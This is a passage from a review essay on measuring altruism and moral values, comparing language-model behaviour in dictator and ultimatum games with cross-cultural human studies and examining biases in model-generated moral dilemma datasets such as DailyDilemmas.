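The request for a justification could matter a good deal. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models in economic games under varying conditions. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step before answering cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reversing the order of the two listed actions cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points. These figures come from games of cooperation, so they don't show how much either change would alter dictator giving.

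The best evidence on the dictator game itself comes from *Benevolent Dictators?* by Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025). They gave eight models the same task in ten neutral wordings, ten times each, and then varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the amount and the unit. Most models usually split the money equally. Otherwise they tended to give more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it.

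Qwen 2.5-7B was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others. All eight models had the same prompts, so at least part of the gap between Llama and Qwen probably comes from the models. It is hard to tell how much, because this study used an older and larger Llama.

Einwiller and colleagues also found that short system prompts, such as one calling the model a helpful assistant, made little difference to most models. The long system prompts written for DeepSeek's chatbot and for Grok made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini. Claude's long prompt had no such effect. Gemini was the most erratic, giving far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less so. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout. A single default figure may therefore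 describe Claude fairly well but Gemini very poorly.

Replacing written dilemmas with a game doesn't remove this sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues guard against it by selecting only features that recur across nine pairs of prompts. But those prompts all ask for just a number in much the same format, so the features may not carry over when a model has to explain its answer.

Human giving depends on the set-up too. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of attempts to reproduce published research, lists a 2014 re-analysis of Engel's data by Zhang and Ortmann. They found his results robust, with the important exception that people give less when the dictator may also *take* money from the other player. This may be because keeping everything looks less mean when the dictator could have done worse. So 28 per cent is an average over particular experimental designs, and a model that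 matched it would not necessarily have a human level of altruism. In any case, none of Bin Tareaf's twelve models reliably came within five percentage points of that average.

### Giving away someone else's money

When a model acts for a user, it gives away the user's money. On some accounts, a gift is altruistic because the giver bears a cost, but here the cost falls on the user, who may not have agreed to it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked what people consider appropriate in that situation.

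In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all eleven whole-pound ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person was dividing the money, and half read that the person had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect their private opinions less than what they thought others would approve of.

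Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But people rated eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model made them, and the difference was larger for divisions that favoured the dictator. People evidently hold a model to a stricter standard than a person when it keeps most of the money for its user. Nearly twice as many people gave the top rating to handing over the whole £10 when a model did it, yet the average rating for that choice did not differ reliably between the groups.

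In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They found refusing a low offer about equally acceptable whether a person or a model had made it, but refusing an offer of more than half was more acceptable if it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think such an offer is unfair to the person the model represents. Overall, they conclude that a model should be neither stingy nor too generous with someone else's money.

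A vector that raises giving only to an equal split fits this norm better than one that pushes giving above half. A developer building a bargaining assistant might therefore prefer Zhang and colleagues' version of altruism, even if a philosopher who measures altruism by sacrifice would call it merely fair. But the norm comes from two Western countries, and Bin Tareaf points out that the experiments behind human averages such as Engel's also relied overwhelmingly on WEIRD participants, mostly at universities in Europe, North America and Israel.

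## Sharing and fairness in fifteen small-scale societies

When university students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta played ultimatum games, their average offers hardly differed, which suggested that people everywhere might share one sense of fairness. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who live by slash-and-burn farming in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered about a quarter of the money, far less than students do, and almost never refused an offer.

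To find out whether the Machiguenga were a fluke, Henrich and eleven other field researchers ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. Three of the societies lived by foraging, six by slash-and-burn farming, four by nomadic herding and two by settled farming. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published the first results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). A team of seventeen gave a fuller account in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005).

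### What people offered

Each pair played once, usually for the local equivalent of a day or two's wages. According to the 2001 paper, players in most of the games did not know whom they were paired with; according to the later one, this was true of all the games. The researchers tested whether people understood the rules and left out those who did not. In Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community, the researcher used packs of cigarettes worth ten days' wages instead of money, because playing for cash would have looked like gambling.

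Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent in industrial societies. These are the 2001 figures for six of the groups:

| Group | Main livelihood | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | Slash-and-burn farming | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | Foraging | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (largest camp) | Foraging | 40% | 5 of 26 |
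| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché, Paraguay | Farming and foraging | 51% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling | 58% | Not comparable |

Refusals in Lamalera are not comparable because the researcher showed people invented offers instead of real ones. The 2005 paper revises a few averages by up to three percentage points, which puts the Quichua of Ecuador, at 25 per cent, just below the Machiguenga.

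Averages can hide what is unusual about a group. The Au offered almost the same on average as people in industrial societies, but they and their neighbours the Gnau often refused offers of *more* than half, about as readily as they refused low ones.

Some of the differences could come from the researchers, since twelve people working in twelve countries will not run a game in exactly the same way. But Henrich used one procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and got average offers of 26, 34 and 48 per cent. In Ecuador, another researcher paired Quichua and Achuar players at random. The Quichua offered 25 per cent and the Achuar 43, although the two peoples live side by side and intermarry.

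### Markets and whale hunts

Henrich and colleagues tried to explain the differences with two features of economic life. One was market integration, or how much people rely on buying and selling. The other was the payoff to cooperation, or how much a livelihood depends on working with people outside the family. A Machiguenga family can feed itself, but a Lamalera whaling canoe needs a crew of a dozen or more, who must then agree on how to divide the whale. In the 2001 analysis, groups that scored higher on either feature tended to make higher offers, and the two features together explained 68 per cent of the variance between the groups' average offers.

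The 2005 analysis puts the figure at 47 per cent. It adjusts for the number of predictors, and it replaces market integration with a broader index that also covers the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. The fitted equation is:

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × *C* + 0.012 × *M*

*C* is a society's rank for payoffs to cooperation and *M* is its score on the market index. The Machiguenga have a *C* of 1 and an *M* of 4.5, so the equation predicts an offer of 34 per cent, eight points above the actual offer. For Lamalera, with a *C* of 7 and an *M* of 9, it predicts 52 per cent, somewhat too low. The equation ranks the two societies correctly but understates the gap between their offers.

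The fieldworkers ranked the societies roughly, by standing in a line, comparing the people they had studied with those their neighbours in line had studied, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the ranks are subjective, and that they cannot tell whether economic life shapes generosity or the other way round.

Both percentages also describe group averages, not individuals. In the 2005 analysis, group membership accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, and age, sex, schooling and wealth did not reliably explain the rest. Some of it is surely noise, since each person made a single decision, but the figure is a reason not to talk about "the Hadza view" of sharing as though every Hadza held it.

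### Gifts, meat and a school fund

Some Au and Gnau players turned down offers of more than half the money. Across much of New Guinea, accepting a gift, even one you didn't ask for, commits you to repay it. The giver may choose when and how, perhaps by calling for political support, and you rank below him until you repay. People therefore often refuse very large gifts, and Henrich and colleagues suggest that Au and Gnau players did the same in the game. They add that many societies dislike excessive generosity, so the number of offers above half may be more unusual than the refusals.

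The researchers interpret other results in the same way. Hadza foragers share meat widely but often grudgingly, because they fear gossip and ostracism. Some hunters wait outside camp until dark to sneak their meat home. In the game, many Hadza made low offers, and others punished them by refusing. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find, and often claim to have caught nothing. In the game, the Aché made generous offers and nobody refused one.

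The Orma case is the most persuasive. The Orma played a *public goods game*, in which players put money into a common pot, the experimenter enlarges it, and everyone gets an equal share whether or not they contributed. They immediately called it "the harambee game", after the collections that Kenyan villages hold to build a school or a road, and contributed 58 per cent of their money on average. Richer households are expected to give more in a real harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee.

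The public goods game had only 24 players, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive. But it helps separate two explanations that usually predict the same thing. If the Orma simply had a generous disposition that grew with wealth, richer players should have offered more in both games. Instead, players seem to have matched each game to a familiar situation and followed the rule for that situation.

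The explanations for the other groups' behavior have less evidence. The researchers did not interview Au and Gnau players after the game, so the gift explanation comes from what anthropologists know of village life and not from the players' own reasons. It also assumes that the habit carries over to an anonymous game, where nobody could have collected the debt. The researcher explained the game to the Aché by comparing it with the way they share out an animal's fat, which may have led some of them to think of meat.

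### Scoring a refused gift

This example assumes that the explanation for the Au is right. Nobody has tested how a trait dataset would treat an Au villager, so the scoring that follows is an inference. The villager refuses a neighbour's offer of 70 coins out of 100, explaining that he would be in the neighbour's debt and could not choose when to repay. The rubric follows Sun and Zhang's description of altruism and, like their negative instructions, counts reciprocity as the opposite of altruism.

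The villager will score close to zero, because he refused out of concern for what he would owe and his choice leaves both men with nothing. Yet his refusal is hard to explain as maximising personal advantage, since he gave up 70 coins, more than twice what the neighbour lost.

If he took the coins and promised to return the favour, he would also lose marks under the rubric, for stressing reciprocity. He could avoid the penalty by taking the money and never mentioning a debt, but he would then be ignoring an obligation under local custom.

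The neighbour would score very well because he gave away most of the money and didn't mention getting anything in return. But if large gifts in his society bring status and a claim on the recipient, he may have been buying influence, and a judge could not tell this from his answer alone.

### Other reasons to play differently

People can share a conception of altruism and still play differently, for several reasons, so a difference in play among the fifteen societies does not by itself show that they hold different conceptions.

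Players may expect different things of each other, and in the ultimatum game a fear of refusal can raise offers. Henrich and colleagues estimated the offer that would have earned a proposer the most, given how often people in the group refused. Average offers were higher than this estimate wherever they could calculate it, though for the Hadza and some of the Sangu of Tanzania the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The higher offers could reflect generosity, or proposers' fear that low offers would be refused. On the most pessimistic estimate of refusals, a Machiguenga proposer should have offered 25 per cent to be safe, and the average offer was 26 per cent.

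The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, but the researchers played it in only three of the societies. The Hadza gave 20 per cent, the Orma 31 and the Tsimane of Bolivia 32. The highest and lowest of these are 12 points apart, compared with 11 points for the same three groups in the ultimatum game. Fear of refusal therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences among them, though three groups are too few to settle the question for all fifteen.

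Players may also be following a habit rather than expressing a value. In a commentary printed with the 2005 paper, the game theorist Ken Binmore argues that people start with whatever social norm the game brings to mind and then adapt as they learn how it works. When students play public goods games repeatedly with new partners, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. On this account, the Orma's generosity reflects the rules of the harambee, which punishes people who don't pay, and might have faded after a few more rounds.

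In another of the commentaries, George Ainslie thinks that players also care about what a choice shows them about their own character. He once told people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma to think only of their winnings. Some cooperated anyway and explained, "I'm just the kind of person who does that." If Ainslie is right, how people play is evidence of what they admire, even in an anonymous game where a good reputation would gain them nothing.

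Small changes in context can shift how much the same population gives. In *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, Jiao and Zhao (2023) had 240 Chinese students read individualist, collectivist or neutral texts before they played. Students who read the individualist texts gave slightly less as dictators and refused more offers than those who read the neutral ones. The difference in giving was only borderline significant, and the tests treat each student's ten rounds as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Even if the effect is real, circling the word "I" in a story is unlikely to have changed the students' conception of altruism, so a shift in giving does not necessarily reflect a change in that conception.

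### Offers, wells and beer

People's choices in the games may also be a poor guide to how they treat others. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action* (2008), tested this among the Tsimane, who forage and farm along rivers in lowland Bolivia. In one village they ran dictator and ultimatum games for about a day's wages and compared the results with the same people's everyday behaviour: who helped dig a village well, how much food people gave outside their immediate family, how often they visited neighbours, and who served or drank home-made beer. In a second village they ran a different giving game, in which a third player could pay to punish the giver, and recorded who contributed to a communal feast.

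Only two of Gurven and Winking's twenty comparisons passed their initial threshold. People who shared more food offered more in the ultimatum game, and people who often drank other households' beer gave less in the dictator game. Neither result survived a correction for the number of tests. The samples were small, from 9 to 35 people, so the study could have missed a weak link. But Gurven and Winking calculate that they should have found as many as thirteen links if behavior in the games had been moderately correlated with daily behavior across all the comparisons.

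Few of the everyday activities were reliably related to one another either. In the only statistically significant pairing of fifteen, men who worked more on the well also tended to serve beer to more visitors. Gurven and Winking suggest that circumstances matter more than a stable generous personality. For example, none of the 14 men who lived by another river, too far away to use the well, worked on it. This is a problem for scoring altruism on a single scale, whether in villagers or language models, because rubrics about sharing food and communal work might produce quite different rankings of the same people.

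Gurven and Winking accept that games do sometimes reflect a group's customs, as with the Orma, but they warn that it is easy to find a matching custom once the results are in. In 1999 the Tsimane village of Cachuela made the lowest contributions in a public goods game, even though its people shared and worked together more visibly than those of other villages. The result made no sense until 2001, when the village broke up after a violent quarrel. The low contributions may have reflected a distrust that the anthropologists had missed. An observer who had expected distrust from the start could have explained them just as easily.

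In *Culture Sometimes Matters*, Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008) compared dictator games across villages of a single people, the Tsimane. Giving differed significantly between villages, and residents knew their own village's pattern. The researchers attribute this to differences in what people expect of one another, not to stable differences in norms of fairness. The distinction is a fine one, because villagers' guesses about what others would give also roughly matched their opinions about what was proper. Still, the results suggest that a village of a hundred people can have its own standard of giving, just as a culture can.

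### The Ik and the famine

The Ik, who live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, were for decades the standard example of a selfish culture. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them in the mid-1960s and described them in *The Mountain People* (1972) as unfriendly, uncharitable and "loveless". He was so appalled that he proposed to round them up in small groups and scatter them across Uganda, so that their culture would disappear. The Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on the book, and Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's "utter selfishness" as an example of how far human cultures can differ.

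A severe famine struck while Turnbull was there, in 1965 and 1966. Bernd Heine, a linguist who worked with the Ik in 1983, sometimes felt he was dealing with an entirely different people from the one Turnbull described. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues combined fieldwork with dictator games in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (2020). Townsend saw households share food, water, beer, clothes and money day to day. The Ik have a saying, *tomora maráŋ* ("it is good to share"), and many believe that earth spirits bring trouble to people who don't.

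The games involved 120 adults, 30 in each of four versions. Each player divided twenty coins, worth roughly a day's wage, between themselves and an anonymous member of the community. One version added nothing else. Another described the recipient as someone in need, perhaps old and hungry. A third began with questions about the spirits, and the fourth did both.

In the plain version of the game, the Ik gave 23.3 per cent, compared with an average of 35.4 per cent across 17 comparable studies. Townsend and colleagues describe the Ik figure as on a par with giving elsewhere, which is a lenient reading. The figure falls within the range they calculated for a new study, but that range runs from 18.9 to 51.9 per cent, so only a group that gave very little or a great deal could have fallen outside it. Players gave significantly more when the game mentioned both need and spirits, but neither made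 a clear difference alone.

The games show that the Ik are not exceptionally selfish, which refutes Turnbull's claim about their culture but does not show that they are unusually generous. The famine matters more than the percentages for the argument about conceptions, because starving people may hoard food and abandon the weak while still believing that they ought to share. An observer who inferred the Ik's values from their behaviour in 1966 would have been badly wrong.

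The definitions the Ik gave Townsend are better evidence of a conception of altruism. When she asked ten people what their word for generosity meant, six mentioned giving to someone in need, and five of ten did so for the word for sharing. This emphasis on need differs from the accounts that define altruism by the giver's sacrifice or by the absence of a return. One man explained that if you keep your grain to yourself, you will still run out in the hungry season, and then nobody will share with you. He plainly expects something back, so his reason for being generous would score lower under a rubric that penalised such expectations.

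A plain dictator game leaves out most of what this conception involves. The recipient is anonymous and isn't described as needy, and the players share cash, which the Ik associate with buying and selling. The Ik share food and housing more readily. They also feel a particular duty to take in friends, members of their parents' clans and in-laws who need a home, though any Ik in serious need has a claim.

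### Family, friends and strangers

Researchers can ask about such loyalties more directly in large surveys. For *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) questioned about 64,000 people in 60 countries through Gallup's world poll, which the Global Preferences Survey had also used. Respondents imagined dividing $1,000, or a comparable local sum, between two other people with the same standard of living, keeping none for themselves. One recipient was a stranger from their own country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared their religion or ethnic background. In a further question, the recipients were a compatriot and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

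This design separates two things that a dictator game runs together: how much people care about others at all, and how they distribute that care. If *a* is the weight a person gives to someone close and *s* the weight they give to a stranger, then under a standard assumption about the value of money they will give the closer person this share:

*a* / (*a* + *s*)

Someone who cares equally about a stranger and a closer person splits the money evenly, whether they care a little or a lot. Strangers received about 26 per cent on average in China, India and Israel, which implies that the closer person counts for nearly three times as much. In Ethiopia strangers received 46 per cent, so the two count almost equally. About a quarter of all respondents split every sum equally, while 17 per cent gave strangers a fifth or less.

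The money was hypothetical, but this comes closer than the games to measuring people's conceptions. Half of the respondents were asked what they thought was *morally right*. Telling some of these respondents to assume that both recipients were equally good people made almost no difference, so people do not seem to favour relatives and friends merely because they think better of them.

Cappelen and colleagues found that people in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial, and many of the most impartial answers came from sub-Saharan Africa. This is evidence against the idea that impartial concern for strangers is peculiarly WEIRD. In Western Europe, the United States and Australia, city-dwellers with degrees were more impartial than their compatriots, but elsewhere they were less so. A rubric that prefers strangers to cousins may well leave out many people, but it would be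 wrong to assume that they are the non-Western ones.

Studies of children give similar results. Butovskaya, Rostovtseva and colleagues (2022), in *Variations in limited resources allocation towards friends and strangers*, asked 2,253 young people aged 5 to 20 to share sweets with an imagined friend and an imagined stranger. When they lost nothing by giving, 91 per cent gave a sweet to the friend and 60 per cent to the stranger. The four Tanzanian groups, including the Hadza, were more generous to strangers than the three groups from Russia, and favoured friends less. Hadza adults, however, made some of the lowest offers in the fifteen-society study. The two studies differ in the players' ages, the game and what was shared, so either one alone would be a poor basis for judging Hadza generosity.

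These studies also have to define their terms. Butovskaya and colleagues call players "egoistic" if they minimised what their partner received, but this looks more like spite in a game where giving takes nothing from the player. Cappelen and colleagues found that 11 per cent of decisions gave the stranger *more* than the closer person. They concluded that many of these respondents had swapped the two amounts by mistake, and they reversed the answers of the 7 per cent of respondents who consistently gave the stranger more. They had a good reason, since the people who gave most to strangers in the survey were less likely to report having helped one recently. Most of their results barely change without the correction. But a few of those respondents may really have believed that strangers should come first, and the correction records them as favouring people closer to them.

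### Disagreement and error

Even if further work found that people in several societies, asked directly, gave incompatible accounts of what an altruistic person does, that would not make those accounts equally good. People have disagreed about slavery, for example, and some of them were wrong. A researcher who thinks that everyone's needs matter equally can learn from the surveys that most people give more to those close to them, and still think that they shouldn't. But given the surveys, the researcher can't present that view as simply what the word "altruism" means.

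People also don't always approve of a common practice that they follow themselves. The Hadza hunter who sneaks his meat home after dark is hiding it from neighbours who would condemn him, so a low score on a rubric would reflect their standard rather than a foreign one.

The Au villager may disagree with the rubric less than he first seems to. He refuses the 70 coins because he thinks they come with a debt. Sun and Zhang's description also treats help given in expectation of a return as less than altruism, so he could agree with the rubric about the gift. He differs from it over the facts, because the rubric treats a large offer as generous and he expects to have to repay it. His refusal benefits nobody, so it isn't altruistic by the rubric's definition, and a score near zero is fair. The mistake is that the dataset then groups his answer with those of people who care only about their own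 advantage.

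## Which moral conflicts a model writes about

If the generator never writes a dilemma about an unwanted gift, the rubric can't misjudge the Au villager, and the measure leaves out that kind of moral conflict. The fifty dilemmas that Claude wrote for Sun and Zhang are too few to show what a model tends to omit, but a much larger collection gives a better idea. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write more than 50,000 everyday moral dilemmas and selected 1,360 of them to find out which values language models favour.

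### From a phrase to a dilemma

Each dilemma grew out of a short phrase describing an action, such as "when you don't like a certain food, eating it". The phrases came from Social Chemistry, an earlier dataset based on posts from Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Chiu and colleagues picked actions that people were likely to disagree about, and GPT-4 did the rest in four steps:

1. It wrote a dilemma in three sentences: a background, a complication and a question with two possible answers. The phrase about food became a dinner at which a friend has gone to great trouble over a dish you dislike. Do you eat it?
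2. For each answer, it wrote a story of about 80 words in which things turn out badly. If you eat the dish you get food poisoning, and if you refuse it your friend is hurt.
3. It listed everyone whom the stories affect, directly or indirectly.
4. It attached values to each of these people and gave a reason for every value.

The values assigned to eating the dish included "respect for others' effort", "self-sacrifice", "care" and "professionalism", the last for the health workers who would treat the food poisoning. Those assigned to refusing it included "honesty" and "authenticity". Chiu and colleagues then dropped every value found in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301. These "fundamental human values" include "partner" and "girlfriend", so they can't have pruned the list much by hand. Finally, they sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics, from family to crime, and drew 80 from each.

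GPT-4's choice of values determines the scores. When a model picks an answer, the scoring counts the values attached to that answer as selected and those attached to the other as neglected. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which reuses the dataset, gives the example of Emma, who must decide whether to make her health status public. The values attached to disclosure are honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and those attached to silence are self, independence and privacy. Suppose a model advises silence because the news would frighten Emma's parents. Most people would see concern for others in that advice, but the scoring would treat it as a preference for self over compassion and love.

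### Plenty of fairness, little purity

Chiu and colleagues classified the values under five established theories. One of them, moral foundations theory, divides moral concerns into five kinds:

- *Care* is sensitivity to suffering and a wish to protect others from harm.
- *Fairness* is a concern for justice, which includes rewarding people who cooperate and punishing those who cheat.
- *Loyalty* is attachment to one's own group and contempt for those who betray it.
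- *Authority* is respect for hierarchy, with its demands of obedience, duty and good leadership.
- *Purity* is an ideal of cleanliness, self-control and spiritual wholesomeness, rooted in feelings of disgust and reverence.

Fairness came up most often, in 35 per cent of the dilemmas, and purity was rare. Under another theory, Aristotle's list of virtues, truthfulness accounted for more than half. Chiu and colleagues interpret such figures as signs of GPT-4's leanings.

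In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare models' answers to a moral questionnaire with the advice the models gave, so they needed dilemmas for all five moral foundations. They took 37 on care, 43 on fairness and 43 on loyalty from DailyDilemmas, but it had too few on authority and purity, so they had to look for those elsewhere.

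The shortage of authority dilemmas is puzzling, since Chiu and colleagues report that every foundation except fairness and purity was about equally common. The two teams probably counted different things. GPT-4 could attach a value such as obedience to anyone a dilemma affects, even a bystander, whereas Jung and colleagues needed dilemmas in which one answer upholds authority and the other goes against it. Authority also looks scarce in the raw counts. In the full set of more than 50,000 dilemmas, "authority" appears 471 times, "respect for authority" 413 times and "altruism" 696 times. At the same rates, they would appear about 13, 11 and 19 times in the final 1,360 dilemmas, though sampling by topic may have changed the proportions.

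This matters for altruism because people often help out of obedience or religious duty. A woman may give alms because her faith requires it, or house a cousin because her father tells her to. A measure built from dilemmas like those above would seldom test how a model treats such help.

### Are such conflicts rare in ordinary life?

GPT-4 may not have caused the shortage. If people seldom face conflicts over authority or purity, a faithful sample of everyday life would contain few of them.

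*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The study used 5,728 dilemmas that people posted in four Reddit forums, which cover careers, friendship, advice from men and advice from women. GPT-4o named the value behind each option, and the team grouped the resulting 2,288 values into ever broader clusters. The four broadest were exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Neither authority nor purity is among them, even though people wrote the dilemmas.

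However, a model named the values and most of the clusters. Chen and colleagues also fixed the number of top-level clusters at four, so smaller concerns had to go into larger ones. Obedience to a parent could easily end up under security or connection. The conflicts also varied by forum. In career advice, security often clashed with growth, while in the other three forums it clashed with respect, connection and commitment. A forum for soldiers or for observant Muslims would presumably differ again, and conflicts that are rare in these four forums may be common elsewhere.

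Jung and colleagues searched two Reddit advice forums for the missing conflicts. For each questionnaire item on authority or purity, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", they retrieved the 50 most similar posts. GPT-4o rewrote the posts in the style of DailyDilemmas, and one of the researchers discarded those that didn't fit. This produced 60 dilemmas about authority and 44 about purity, so people do face such conflicts.

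They don't seem to be common on Reddit, though. The questionnaire has six items for each foundation, which allows up to 300 posts per foundation, so even the closest matches often failed to qualify or turned up more than once. Some that did qualify relate to purity only loosely. In one, a family friend refuses to shower, and confronting her counts as upholding purity. Someone who thinks of purity as holiness might not see the connection.

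GPT-4 also seems to steer dilemmas towards themes it often writes about. It turned a phrase about booking a table at a fine restaurant into a dilemma about pretending to celebrate an anniversary to get better service. It turned "staying at a stable job" into one about exposing a pharmaceutical company that hides a drug's side effects. Neither phrase mentions honesty, yet both dilemmas centre on it. Chiu and colleagues selected these examples, so they may not be typical, but they are consistent with the whole set, in which truthfulness predominates.

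Both explanations are therefore probably partly right. A direct test would classify the original phrases and the finished dilemmas by moral foundation and compare the two. If purity made up 8 per cent of the phrases but only 2 per cent of the dilemmas, most of the shortage would come from the generator.

Chiu and colleagues' checks against human writing can't settle the matter. They took 30 divisive Reddit posts, retrieved the three most similar dilemmas for each, and themselves judged about half of those dilemmas to be really similar. The standard was generous, since a dilemma had to meet only one of four criteria, such as describing a situation the poster might face later. In one pair that both raters accepted, the post came from a father of two small boys whose wife wanted him to give up Dungeons & Dragons, and the dilemma was about a video gamer whose new partner feels neglected. For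 five closely matching posts, the team also found about 60 per cent of the dilemmas' values in readers' comments.

Thirty posts are too few to show whether rare conflicts are underrepresented. The original phrases also came from Reddit, so a conflict that Reddit users don't discuss would be missing from both the dataset and the check. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit mostly represents Western views.

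### Dilemmas from novels and films

Fiction offers another supply of human conflicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a Gemma model extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. The model also translated each one into logic, as a premise *P* and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. A program then checked three conditions:

- *P* and *D*₁ can both hold;
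- *P* and *D*₂ can both hold;
- *P*, *D*₁ and *D*₂ cannot all hold.

A dilemma that passes allows a person to fulfil either duty but not both. Of the 185, 156 passed.

The set of dilemmas drawn from human texts was unbalanced. *Les Misérables* supplied 88 of the 185 dilemmas. Compassion was the most frequent value, at 22.2 per cent, followed by honesty at 10.3 per cent, while legal obedience accounted for only 4.9 per cent. The emphasis on compassion is unsurprising, since the main source is a novel about a convict transformed by a bishop's mercy. Other books would have given a different mix. The set also depended on a model, Gemma, which classified passages by whether they contained a dilemma.

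De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then trained a smaller Gemma model on the 156 dilemmas. The model wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded those it judged best. In a separate run, they used model-written dilemmas that had passed the same logical test.

| Behaviour after training | Untrained model | Trained on novels | Trained on model-written dilemmas |
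|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | About 7.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | About 48.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | About 11.8% |

Training on either kind of dilemma made the model much more consistent, and the small difference in consistency between the two could be chance. The model trained on synthetic dilemmas sided with the narrator more often, but so did a model trained on the novels with one technical setting changed. The team therefore attributes only the more direct advice to the novels, and even that is uncertain because they ran each version once.

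The model-written dilemmas were not obviously narrower either. In samples of 25 dilemmas, they involved 31 distinct values, compared with 25 for the novels.

The experiment does not show that the source of the dilemmas makes little difference to a trait dataset. The reward depended on how well the model argued, whichever duty it favoured, and none of the tests measured which values it preferred afterwards. A training set that emphasised compassion could have made the model more compassionate without changing any figure in the table.

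Another question is whether models respond differently to text that a model wrote. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 307 dilemmas, about half of them based on film plots that GPT-5 models had turned into choices between two options. It adds two more options to each dilemma, a compromise and a way of reframing the conflict. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

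Human participants chose an added option about equally often whether a person had written it (60 per cent) or GPT-5 had (62 per cent). Fifteen language models chose the added option 41 per cent of the time when a person had written it and 82 per cent of the time when GPT-5 had. Authorship may not be the cause, because the options written by people and by GPT-5 belong to different dilemmas, but open models from other developers showed the same gap as GPT-5. If authorship is the cause, a target model may favour an answer in a model-written dataset for its style rather than the value it represents.

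The human choices are also evidence against the two-answer format of DailyDilemmas. Most people compromised or reframed the problem when they could, but the dinner guest can't choose to eat a little and praise the cooking.

### Whole posts as seeds

A generator has to invent nearly everything when it starts from a phrase, but less when it starts from a complete human post. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, started from such posts to simulate people asking a chatbot who was in the wrong in a quarrel. They used Reddit posts that earlier researchers had sorted by type of conflict, such as theft or unintended harm. They kept only posts that divided readers, with no verdict getting more than 60 per cent of the votes, and chose one for each of 23 types. GPT-4.1 Mini then wrote three new queries for each combination of conflict type and one of ten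 relationships, such as partner or coworker, for a total of 690. Two people checked 100 of the queries and found that 85 per cent sounded human, matched the assigned conflict and relationship, and met the team's other requirements.

The main advantage is that researchers choose the types of conflict before the generator writes anything. If purity is missing from the list of 23, they can notice the gap and add a post about purity. They can also narrow the range on purpose. Ayad and Mitra allowed only low-stakes, divisive conflicts between the narrator and at least one other person, which suited their study but leaves little room for duties towards distant strangers.

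Each post produces thirty queries, so the generator still supplies much of their content. This includes what happened, what each person wanted and how the narrator tells the story, and such details can determine who seems to be in the right. For example, a post might be about a man who refuses to lend his brother money. His refusal will usually look prudent if the brother is a gambler in most versions, and callous if the brother is ill. Either set of queries would pass a check that the text sounds human and the conflict is of the right type.

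| Dilemmas | Human starting point | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | A phrase | The situation, the conflict, its consequences and the values |
| Ayad and Mitra | One post for thirty queries | The events, the people's motives and the narrator's account |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Four novels | Which conflicts to extract, and how to state the duties |
| Jung and colleagues, on authority and purity | One post for each dilemma | A shorter wording, the possible actions and a label |

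Rewriting one post at a time, as Jung and colleagues did, leaves the model the fewest choices, but it requires a suitable post for every dilemma. An English-language advice forum is unlikely to contain a post from an Au villager wondering how to turn down a neighbour's gift, so researchers who want that dilemma in a dataset would have to collect it in New Guinea.

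## Rubrics by language models and by philosophers

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write scoring criteria that set out what a good answer to each of 1,000 dilemmas contains. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, then had language models write criteria for 500 of the same dilemmas, so the models' criteria can be compared with the philosophers'.

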